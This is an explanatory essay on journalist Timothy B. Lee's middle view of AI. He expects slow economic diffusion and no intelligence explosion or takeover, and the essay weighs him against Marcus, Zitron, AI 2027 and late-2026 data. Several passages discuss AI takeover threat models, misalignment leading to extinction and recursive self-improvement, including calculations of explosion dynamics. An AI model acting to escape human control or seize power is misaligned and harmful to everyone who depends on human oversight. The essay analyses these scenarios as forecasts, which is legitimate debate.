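# Timothy B. Lee's middle position on AI: a major technology without an intelligence explosion

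## What does Timothy B. Lee say about the future of AI?

Timothy B. Lee is a technology journalist and the founder of Understanding AI, a newsletter about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how it affects the economy. He thinks AI is useful and will matter a great deal, but that its effects will take years or decades to arrive. He doubts that AI will improve itself at explosive speed or take control of the world. He holds a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and spent more than a decade reporting on technology, economics and public policy, including for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, according to the notes for Urgent Futures' podcast interview *How Does AI Actually Work, & How is it Changing Our World?* In 2023 he paused an earlier newsletter, Full Stack Economics, to start Understanding AI, as the podcaster Razib Khan mentions in *Timothy B. Lee*.

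Other people also write for the newsletter, so an opinion published there isn't necessarily Lee's. For example, Kai Williams wrote the November 2026 article about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI found (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

### Between two camps

Lee gave the clearest account of his view in an October 2025 essay for Understanding AI, written just after he attended The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Many people there were "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near and will change everything. AGI, or human-level AI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Lee joined a role-playing exercise run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 report, which forecasts human-level AI soon and superhuman AI shortly afterwards. He also heard a talk by Nate Soares, who expects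 superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) to kill everyone.

The opposite camp had fewer people at the conference, but Lee sat on a panel with one of its best-known members, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had recently argued in a New York Times article that today's general-purpose systems make things up and make mistakes, and that this may be why the promised profits and productivity haven't appeared. He cited a study by MIT's NANDA initiative in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return, and a projection that AI companies' revenue would fall $800 billion short by the end of 2030. He advised building narrow tools for particular problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus added that faith in scaling (making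 models better by making them bigger) as a route to AGI had dissipated, and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Running a large language model costs money every time somebody uses it, and the commentator Ed Zitron thinks the answers aren't worth that cost. He therefore expects that OpenAI will never turn a profit and will collapse within a few years, and he suggests that its failure could spread through the technology industry as Lehman Brothers' did through finance in 2008.

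Lee places his view between two extremes. He agrees with the AGI-pilled that current AI has "genuinely impressive capabilities" and will probably keep improving over the coming months and years. He also accepts that AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. But unlike them, he wrote, "I don't think we're very close to human-level intelligence," and he doesn't expect AI to cause massive social and economic change any time soon.

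Lee shares the sceptics' doubt about AGI and agrees that companies are having trouble putting AI to work. But he thinks the industry will probably be profitable in the long run and calls OpenAI's basic business model "perfectly reasonable", which is nearly the opposite of what Zitron says.

He also thinks Marcus misread the MIT study. The 95% failure rate applied to custom tools built for businesses. Pilots of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude were successfully implemented 40% of the time, and employees spoke well of them. Lee sees the failures as a sign that companies are just starting to learn how to use a new technology. The finding also slightly weakens the case for Marcus's advice, since the specialised products did worse than the general ones, though a custom office tool is very different from AlphaFold.

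The two camps disagree about both how useful AI is now and how soon it will match people, and possibly about more, so Lee isn't simply halfway between them. Kokotajlo is bullish on both questions, while Zitron mostly disputes that AI is useful now. Lee is bullish on usefulness but doubtful about human-level AI, so his view of AGI is much closer to Marcus's than to Kokotajlo's. Lee's description of the sceptics as people who think AI is "practically useless" is also somewhat unkind to Marcus, who objects to unreliable general-purpose models and would like to see more tools like AlphaFold.

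### Three claims that can come apart

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divides the view that Lee opposes into three claims: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Lee's own view also contains several claims, which need separate treatment because the evidence could easily disprove one without disproving the others.

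Lee expects AI to change the economy slowly. He regards it as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies bring benefits through diffusion, their spread through firms and households, which includes the reorganising people have to do before they can use them well. Lee expects this to take years at a single company and possibly decades across the whole economy.

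Lee also claims that there will be no intelligence explosion. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. This comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the complete form, in which AI systems could fully build their own successors. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up, so that capabilities rise very far in a short time. A fast takeoff is an explosion that takes AI from human level to superintelligence within months or a few years. Lee accepts that AI will help to improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. In 2024 he wrote that it would be "many years—if ever" before companies stopped hiring people to oversee the process, and he quoted the passage in the October 2025 essay.

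Lee's remaining claim is that AI will not take over the world, in the sense of gaining lasting control over it against human wishes. Most people who fear a takeover think the root problem is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *The Problem* (Soares, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Lee's October 2025 essay reports Soares's conclusion but doesn't reply to it. Lee gives his reasons elsewhere, including in a mid-2023 interview in the newsletter Faster, Please!, where his main argument was that the physical world is too complicated for software to conquer (*Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*).

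Most of these claims seem largely independent of one another, so someone could accept some and reject others.

Capabilities could advance quickly inside the AI companies while hospitals, schools and building sites changed little. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who don't worry much about catastrophe now believe, roughly, that AGI will arrive very soon but take a long time to transform the real world. Conversely, models only somewhat better than today's could spread through offices much faster than computers did and put many people out of work, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion need not end in a takeover if alignment works. Slow diffusion is little protection against a takeover, because a hostile system wouldn't have to wait for the average firm to redesign its workflows.

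Lee's claim about the intelligence explosion matters most because his other two claims partly depend on it. His case for slow economic change assumes that people will have to do the reorganising by trial and error, but superintelligent systems might do much of it themselves. They might also get around the physical obstacles that reassure him about a takeover. If he is wrong about the explosion, he would have to revise his other arguments, but he could be wrong about the pace of office automation and still be right about everything else.

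### "As transformative as the internet"

Lee's comparison of AI to the internet goes back to April 2023, when he predicted in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023) that AI would have a significant effect on the economy, "perhaps even bigger than the Internet". His view is commonly shortened to the claim that AI will be about as transformative as the internet, which leaves out his suggestion that AI might be the larger of the two.

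Lee wrote one essay as a belated answer to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had declared in 2011 that software was "eating the world". Lee looked back at the startups of the following decade and found that software had upended music, journalism and other information businesses, but had changed health care, education, housing and transportation only modestly. He suspected that the internet's largest effects were cultural, and pointed out that American economic growth had slowed during the internet era. He expected "a similar story with AI". People who sit at a computer all day would probably feel they were living through a revolution, but the effect on most people's daily lives would be "correspondingly modest".

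By October 2025, Lee had switched to comparing AI with electric motors and personal computers, and said it had "immense potential" that would take "years, if not decades, to fully unlock". This may be a larger claim than the one he made in 2023, but he used the electric motor to show how long a technology can take to deliver its benefits, and didn't say that AI would matter as much as electricity. He doesn't quantify the eventual effect in either essay, so this part of his view is hard to test, though the timing is easier to check.

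In the October 2025 essay, Lee describes his position as "between these extremes" and as a "middle interpretation" of the evidence, though he doesn't call himself a moderate. A review in the magazine Reason took the newsletter's main lesson to be that AI is a "normal-ish technology" with "normal-ish impacts" (*Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*). Jesse Damiani, the host of Urgent Futures, found Lee more optimistic than himself but not "a blind booster". The word "normal" can mislead here, because its best-known use covers some very large changes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

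### What has changed since 2023

Lee's view has changed most clearly on AGI. In the mid-2023 interview with Faster, Please!, he said it "really does seem like we are getting close" to AGI. He had followed the idea for about 20 years, through writers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but had always assumed it was too far off to think about very hard. He started to take it seriously because large language models were such a big jump. A little over two years later, after the models had improved a great deal, he wrote that human-level intelligence was not very close.

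Some of this may be a matter of definition. In 2023 Lee described AGI as something "at least roughly as capable as humans at many cognitive tasks". The models of 2025 arguably already met that standard, since it requires only "many" tasks rather than "most". The October 2025 essay doesn't mention the earlier remark, so it is hard to tell how much Lee changed his mind and how much he was using a stricter standard.

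His economic forecast, by contrast, hardly changed. In 2023 he thought AGI was getting close but still expected most jobs to survive, because so much of the economy is physical work and customers often like dealing with a person. Evidence that AGI is nearer than he thought in 2025 would count against his view of AI progress, but he had already made his case about jobs without assuming that AGI was far away.

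The October 2025 essay relies heavily on an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought useful AI agents would take a decade. Within two months Karpathy had tried newer coding agents and sounded very different, at least about software. He was describing a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in programming, as 80,000 Hours recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

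In *Is the AI Takeoff Starting?* (May 2026), Lee and the journalist Robert Wright discussed whether AI is a normal technology. Their topics included Anthropic's Mythos model and the "METR curve", a chart of AI models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Also in 2026, the economist Brad DeLong recommended Lee's 2023 essay and credited him with a "well-deserved victory lap" on AI and jobs.

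Lee's most recent general statement, from July 23, 2026, is about jobs. The commentator Matt Yglesias had said on his podcast that economists were underrating the threat, and Lee offered to debate him there. According to Yglesias's summary in Slow Boring's *Will AI take your job*, Lee and the podcast's co-host, Jerusalem Demsas, think AI will displace jobs, but at roughly the gradual pace at which work normally changes. They argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so when software takes over some, workers spend more time on the rest, and that people will often pay extra for a human. The episode's summary, *Why AI might not replace us after all*, describes Lee and Demsas as believing there is "enough time to adapt".

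These are other people's paraphrases, and they cover only the economic claim. The latest statement on record of Lee's whole view in his own words is from October 2025.

Yglesias thinks Lee is too pessimistic about the technology and too generous about people. He says nobody wants to watch a robot play football in place of Lionel Messi, but most workers aren't stars at anything, and plenty of them are mediocre. He also thinks economists rely too much on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution and too little on longer-run history. The podcast's heading for Lee's reply is "it's all about timescales". If that heading represents his view fairly, the two men differ more over how long AI will take to replace a great deal of human work than over whether it will, and Lee's case depends on his reasons for expecting it to be slow.

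## Why does Lee expect AI to change the economy slowly?

Lee has given two reasons to expect slow change. In April 2023 he stressed that most of the economy consists of physical work and personal service, which software does little to change. In October 2025 he stressed that companies need years to learn how to use a new technology. The two reasons are compatible, but the first implies a limit on how large AI's effect can be, while the second implies only a delay.

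### Why software didn't eat the world

In his 2011 essay about software, Andreessen predicted that startups would invade one established industry after another. His firm invested in Airbnb that year and in the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2013. To see how the prediction had turned out, Lee listed successful internet startups founded since 2009.

Many of them, such as Instagram, Slack and Zoom, entered fields that technology companies already dominated. Stripe and Venmo put modern interfaces on traditional financial services, while the cryptocurrency firms that hoped to replace banks were still far from mainstream. The companies that best fitted Andreessen's prediction sold something physical, such as rides, scooters or office space, and most struggled. WeWork failed to disrupt commercial property, and shares in the scooter company Bird lost 97% of their value in less than two years. Airbnb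 and Uber looked likely to last, but Airbnb had only a modest share of lodging, and Lee considered ride-hailing a marginal improvement on ordinary taxis.

Lee concluded that Silicon Valley had underestimated how complicated the physical world is, and that people were making the same mistake about AI. Most of the American economy delivers things like homes, cars, restaurant meals and haircuts.

Lee pointed out that American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rose more between 1962 and 1992 than between 1992 and 2022. He thinks the internet did little for material living standards, so his comparison of AI with the internet is more modest than it sounds. But the GDP figures are weak evidence that the internet did little, because growth might have been even slower without it.

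The startups are also an imperfect guide to AI because they mostly arranged work for people to do, while AI could do some of the work itself. Uber's software, for example, found the passenger, but a person drove the car.

### Plumbers, baristas and bank tellers

Lee argued that physical jobs require more than intelligence. A plumber has to climb ladders, carry heavy objects and do delicate work by hand, so even software that understood plumbing perfectly would need a body that nobody knew how to build. At a 2015 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, many humanoid robots fell over while trying to do things like open a door or turn a valve. In early 2023 Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot had just acquired claws, and it crushed whatever it picked up. These examples are old now, but Lee's other point about robots doesn't depend on them. He expected that even after somebody built a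 good robot, it would take many years to manufacture enough of them to affect the labour market.

Lee argued that even if millions of capable robots existed, customers would still pay for human company. He wouldn't leave his two-year-old with a robot babysitter, even one proven to be safe. Starbucks could automate its coffee, but in 2012 it told baristas to stop making several drinks at once, because customers had complained that the process felt mechanical. Lee expected many teachers, doctors and judges to keep their jobs because of the same preference.

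Lee conceded that poorer patients might have to talk to a chatbot first while richer ones saw a doctor on demand. If human service is a luxury, many customers who would rather have a person could still choose a machine that is much cheaper. They may be even less willing to pay extra for a person if, as Yglesias complains, plenty of workers are mediocre.

Lee used the cash machine as an example of software automating only part of a job. Banks installed hundreds of thousands of them in the 1980s and 1990s, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of American bank tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010. The example ends before most people banked by phone, so it doesn't show what happens to tellers when customers stop visiting branches.

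Lee made a similar prediction about programmers. GitHub's coding assistant was already raising their productivity by 20 to 50 percent, and he thought most companies would respond by producing more software rather than cutting staff. So far he seems to be right about total employment. The columnist Ip noted in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) that the number of software developers was up 5% in January 2026.

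Finally, Lee argued that if AI replaced many workers across the economy, it would put downward pressure on wages and prices. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could then cut interest rates, and Congress could spend more or lower taxes. People would have more money, and some of what they bought would require human workers.

In December 2026 the Federal Reserve has no such room. Inflation is 3.7%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that most observers expect a rate rise on December 9. Lee was describing what would follow if AI destroyed jobs quickly, so this doesn't refute him. But the remedy might not be available if AI displaced workers while something else was pushing prices up.

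The argument also depends on people remaining better than machines at something customers want. The blog Jabberwocking argues that this would not hold for true artificial intelligence, which by definition could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Extra spending would then create more work for machines. The preference for human company that Lee describes would still save some jobs, but perhaps not enough.

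### Electric motors and the diffusion lag

In the October 2025 essay for Understanding AI, Lee relied on economic history instead. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Three years later, another economist, Paul David, suggested that this was because companies often need decades to take full advantage of a new technology.

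David's main example was the electric motor, which came on the market in the 1880s but didn't become common in factories until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a giant shaft that drove all the machines. Electric motors were small enough to put one at each workstation, which saved energy, made the factory safer and let managers arrange the machines more freely. But to get those benefits, owners had to redesign the factory. Architects and engineers had to work out the details separately for many kinds of plant, and it took years of trial and error to train enough people in the new approach.

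David thought computers were going through a similar "diffusion lag". This time, companies had to rearrange how they collected and passed on information. Intel released its first general-purpose microchips in the early 1970s, but American productivity didn't boom until 1997 to 2004, around when many companies had finally built computers into their workflows. Lee says nobody knows how much of the boom was due to computers, and Karpathy, whom he quotes with approval, doubts that computers are visible in GDP at all.

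The lag was about 40 years for electric motors and about 25 for computers. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but a 25-year lag from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in the late 2040s.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually reorganise around them. Workplaces can therefore change slowly even while models improve quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to safety than Lee does, and expect caution and regulation to delay AI in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. They also expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI, while Lee mostly expects workers to spend more time on whatever AI can't do. Their comparison with electricity allows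 for a very large eventual effect, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's 2023 forecast of a "modest" effect on most people's daily lives.

### What the MIT study found

Lee thought the MIT NANDA study showed companies at the start of this kind of learning. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They estimated what share of organisations had reached each stage with general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, and with tools built for a particular task:

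| Share of organisations that | General-purpose models | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% is every organisation outside the 5%, including the 80% that never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool, so Marcus was wrong to describe it as a figure for companies that had. Lee made a similar mistake when he wrote that pilots of general-purpose models succeeded 40% of the time. Among organisations that ran a pilot, about 83% succeeded with general-purpose models, according to the study, and 25% with task-specific tools. The study's summary adds to the confusion by also saying that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" produce large returns.

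The corrected figures make AI look more useful than either man suggested, and general-purpose models still have a much higher success rate than task-specific tools. But the two rates may not measure the same thing. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Challapally and colleagues give no such definition for general-purpose models, which they say mainly help individuals rather than increase company profits. The 83% might mostly reflect how easy chatbots are to adopt. The researchers themselves call their numbers only "directionally accurate", since they come from interviews rather than company records.

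Lee blames the failures on companies' inexperience, but Challapally and colleagues mostly blame tools that don't retain context, learn from feedback or fit well into existing workflows. Progress will probably be slow if companies have to redesign their workflows, as factories did, but a better product could remove the main obstacle within months if that obstacle is the software's lack of memory. Challapally and colleagues have some interest in blaming the tools, since they promote their own NANDA framework as part of the infrastructure for AI systems that can remember and adapt.

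Some companies were already moving fast. The best mid-sized firms took about 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while large ones took nine months or more. Workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription.

### How much the timing matters

A hypothetical calculation, not Lee's own, shows how his two arguments fit together. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 20% of all costs in the economy. Total costs fall by 10%, and productivity rises by about 10%. If that gain takes 20 years, it adds about 0.5% a year, which would be easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. If it takes five years, it adds 1.9% a year, enough to roughly double the usual growth rate of American productivity.

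Even if AI did tasks that account for 20% of total costs for free, the other 80% would remain. Lee's argument about physical work is a reason to think the affected share is small, and his argument about learning is a reason to assume 20 years rather than five, though a critic could dispute either number.

### The economy in late 2026

In the latest Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The figure is above 60% in computing and publishing, while growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. This roughly matches Lee's description of knowledge spreading from the most technologically sophisticated firms to the laggards. But the survey counts any use in any business function, so it doesn't show how many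 firms have reorganised.

AI's clearest economic effect so far is investment. Companies around the world will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, and Lichtenberg thinks this looks more like a spending boom than a productivity revolution. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce. One workplace analytics firm found that people who use AI work 90 minutes more per day than those who don't, though busy people may be more likely to use it. Weak productivity fits Lee's view, but it fits Zitron's just as well, because a useful technology that spreads slowly looks much the same in its early years as a useless one.

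Job losses from AI have been small. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a monthly record of 38,579 in May 2026 and was down to 1,265 by October.

These counts leave out firms that quietly stop hiring. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. But the bank also estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

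Young workers may be doing worse. An August 2026 Stanford study found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Researchers disagree about how much of this AI caused. In one study that Brookings describes, unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. In another, job postings fell more in those occupations, but the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year.

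DeLong had this sort of record in mind when he congratulated Lee in 2026. He wrote that people once expected coal, steam and textile machinery to eat the world, but these technologies ate only "an important slice", as software did later, and AI will probably do the same. The Industrial Revolution is a much better precedent for slow change than for modest change, since it eventually altered how almost everyone lived and worked.

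### The robotaxi forecast

Lee's near-term forecast about driverless taxis was almost exactly right. In the mid-2023 interview with Faster, Please!, when the two leading companies operated in a couple of cities, he expected "maybe a dozen cities in two or three years" and dozens or hundreds in five to ten years. About three years later, at the start of September 2026, Waymo, Google's sister company, expanded from 11 cities to 14 by opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed two weeks later.

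Lee thought most of the technical problems with driverless taxis had been solved by 2023, and that the main work left was to cut costs and organise the service in each new city. This work can be slow. Waymo had planned to start a commercial service in London in September 2026, but by late August it had none of the three official approvals it needed, as Popa reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

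In California, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars drove nearly half their third-quarter miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so the company still has to improve the economics of its service.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Robotaxis need cars, depots and permits, but an office worker can start using a chatbot on a computer the company already owns. Factory owners in the 1880s couldn't adopt electric motors that easily, which is a reason to expect AI to spread much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption figures exaggerate the change because they include occasional users along with people who depend on AI. That seems right about 2026, but casual use is also how employees find out what AI is good for, so the trial and error Lee describes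 might go faster than it did with electric motors.

A more serious problem for Lee's argument is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over a whole job done at a computer. It would read the same emails and attend the same meetings as the person it replaced, so the company wouldn't have to redesign anything. Lee thinks such a straight replacement "probably won't be possible", and the NANDA study supports him for the tools of early 2025. But his claim is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and the history of electric motors can't settle it, because no motor could help redesign the factory, as AI might.

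The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If Amodei is right, the plumbers and nurses in Lee's argument would still keep their jobs for some time, but Lee would have been wrong about how slowly AI would change office work.

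The unemployment rate doesn't yet show which view is right. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but Rainey notes that this was because people left the workforce, while the number of jobs shrank by 6,000. Low unemployment now also doesn't rule out heavy job losses later, because companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, according to the Goldman research that Lichtenberg describes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). The next recession will therefore be a harder test of Lee's forecast than the job figures so far. Goldman expects nearly full employment through 2027 and a larger effect from AI after that, as Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026).

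## Why does Lee doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself?

In AI 2027, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to improve itself rapidly once it reaches human level, and then to speed up science and economic growth enormously. The course notes *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* describe how this would happen. AI companies would fill whole data centres with models that run experiments and write training material, called synthetic data. This would make the models smarter, and breakthroughs in model design would speed the process up further.

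"We're not going to get a 'fast takeoff' in 2027," Lee (2025) wrote on 1 May in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*. The post recommended three articles instead of analysing the scenario in full, so his own reasons have to come from essays he wrote before and after it.

### AI already helps to build AI

Lee thinks recursive self-improvement has already started and isn't very dramatic. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 essay in Understanding AI, he counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper about its Llama 3.1 language models where Meta had used Llama-based models to filter out bad training data or generate good data. For example, Meta described what a good web document looked like and had Llama 2 judge which documents qualified.

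Meta credited 736 people with helping to create Llama 3.1, compared with around 170 for Llama 2. Lee concluded that nobody simply "designs" a modern AI system. Companies have to collect data, develop better architectures and build huge computing clusters, and he expected this to take a large staff and months of work even with a great deal of help from AI. He therefore rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scenario, in which an AI redesigns itself and might become superintelligent in "minutes, hours, or days". The scenario reminded him of a film about Alan Turing in which half a dozen mathematicians break the German codes, although thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park.

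Lee did expect AI's share of the work to grow. He wrote that coding agents might produce 80, 90 or 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years. But he didn't expect a clear moment when AI would take over from human programmers. Even if there were one, he argued, productivity might not jump, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

In the interview that Lee discussed in October 2025 for Understanding AI, Karpathy described the change as gradual: "We're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades." He pointed out that programmers have long used software to write software. A compiler, for instance, translates a programmer's instructions into the low-level code that a processor runs.

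Karpathy also thought that current training methods were too crude to produce human-level intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning and then receive a single judgement on whether its final answer was right. A person would review the steps and find the mistake. Karpathy expected that AI companies would need a major new algorithm to fix this, followed by "three or four or five more". We can't tell from his later enthusiasm for coding agents whether he still thinks so.

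The history of compilers is a good reply to Bostrom, who expected a sudden break. It is a weaker reply to AI 2027, because continuous progress can still become very fast. Compilers saved programmers a lot of time, but people still had to think of the improvements to the next compiler. If AI starts to do that too, the history of compilers may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

### Chess, rockets and new knowledge

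Lee had made a more general argument in a November 2023 essay on superintelligence for Understanding AI. He thought people had drawn the wrong lessons from chess about what intelligence can do. A chess program can look ahead because every move has a known result, but he wrote that "most real-world problems are not like that". Planning a war or running a company takes knowledge, much of which exists only in private databases and people's heads.

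One reader objected that chess isn't simple either, which seems right. The game has too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all, so chess programs have always depended on rules of thumb, such as treating a rook as worth five points. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own rules of thumb in nine hours of playing against itself. But it could practise without limit only because its programmers could give it the exact rules of the game, and nobody can do that for a war.

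Lee and his readers then argued about rockets. He conceded that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team could, but said somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader suggested simulating the launch. Lee replied that any practical simulation has to simplify, and that only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were safe. A supplier might also send a part that didn't match its specifications. The reader answered that engineers don't build trial skyscrapers and watch them collapse, because they already know enough to get a new design right the first time. And an AI that still needed some tests could move much faster than people do if it needed fewer of them.

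I would say the reader had the better of the last point, but the exchange matters less for self-improvement than it may seem.

AI research experiments run on computers, so a laboratory can try thousands of small variations at once and doesn't have to worry about a supplier sending the wrong part. But each experiment still needs processors and time, and a full training run can take months. The force of Lee's argument that progress requires contact with the world therefore depends, in AI research, on how much computing power is available.

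He applied the same reasoning to synthetic data. He told readers that in most domains it could only summarise knowledge already in the training set, and that new knowledge had to come from "interactions with the external world". Mathematics is now a clear exception. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Kai Williams reported in Lee's newsletter. A computer checked every step in the proof language Lean, and the Lean community certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof doesn't contradict Lee outright, because he had said "most domains", but it shows that AI can help to discover something important by reasoning alone where a computer can check the answer.

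### Two calculations

The dispute depends largely on how much of AI research is hard to automate and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Nobody has measured either one well. Two hypothetical calculations, neither of them Lee's, show why they matter.

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other 20%. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, about 3.6 times faster, and 20 of those days go to the work AI didn't speed up. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take those 20 days, so it could be at most five times faster.

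This supports Lee's view that people will limit the pace for a long time, but it undermines his claim that a final handover to AI needn't matter much. If AI does 95% of the work, the whole can go at most 20 times faster, rather than five, and at 99% the limit is 100 times, because the last few human tasks hold back everything else. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Lee's 2024 essay, writing that self-improvement becomes a dominant force only "once the last few human bottlenecks are automated".

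For the other calculation, suppose AI does all the research and computing power is no constraint. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Every doubling of the software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the software doing the research has also become twice as productive, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

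| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 31 years |

With r above 1 there is an explosion, and with r below 1 progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Taken literally, the top row leads to infinite capability after about three and a half years, which nobody expects. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the obstacles in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that AI would improve in rounds, because each AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of a round the generation time. To reach infinite capability by a fixed date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero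 quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

Training runs that take months rule out superintelligence in an afternoon, which helps Lee's case against Bostrom. They help less against AI 2027, because Ord shows that progress can still be faster than exponential when every round takes the same time, if each round brings a large enough improvement.

*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* also points out that AI progress can speed up greatly without an explosion. Suppose AI software has been doubling every year, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Even with r at 0.5, the next three doublings take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. The company makes more than three years' progress in one year, and then progress slows. An observer that year could easily mistake the speedup for the start of an explosion.

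### What happened in 2026

Lee's forecast about coding came true within two years. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let people produce about four times as much.

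METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined whether the models themselves were improving faster. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

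Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic, concerned that the evidence might help competitors, removed most of what METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when talk of an intelligence explosion was good for business.

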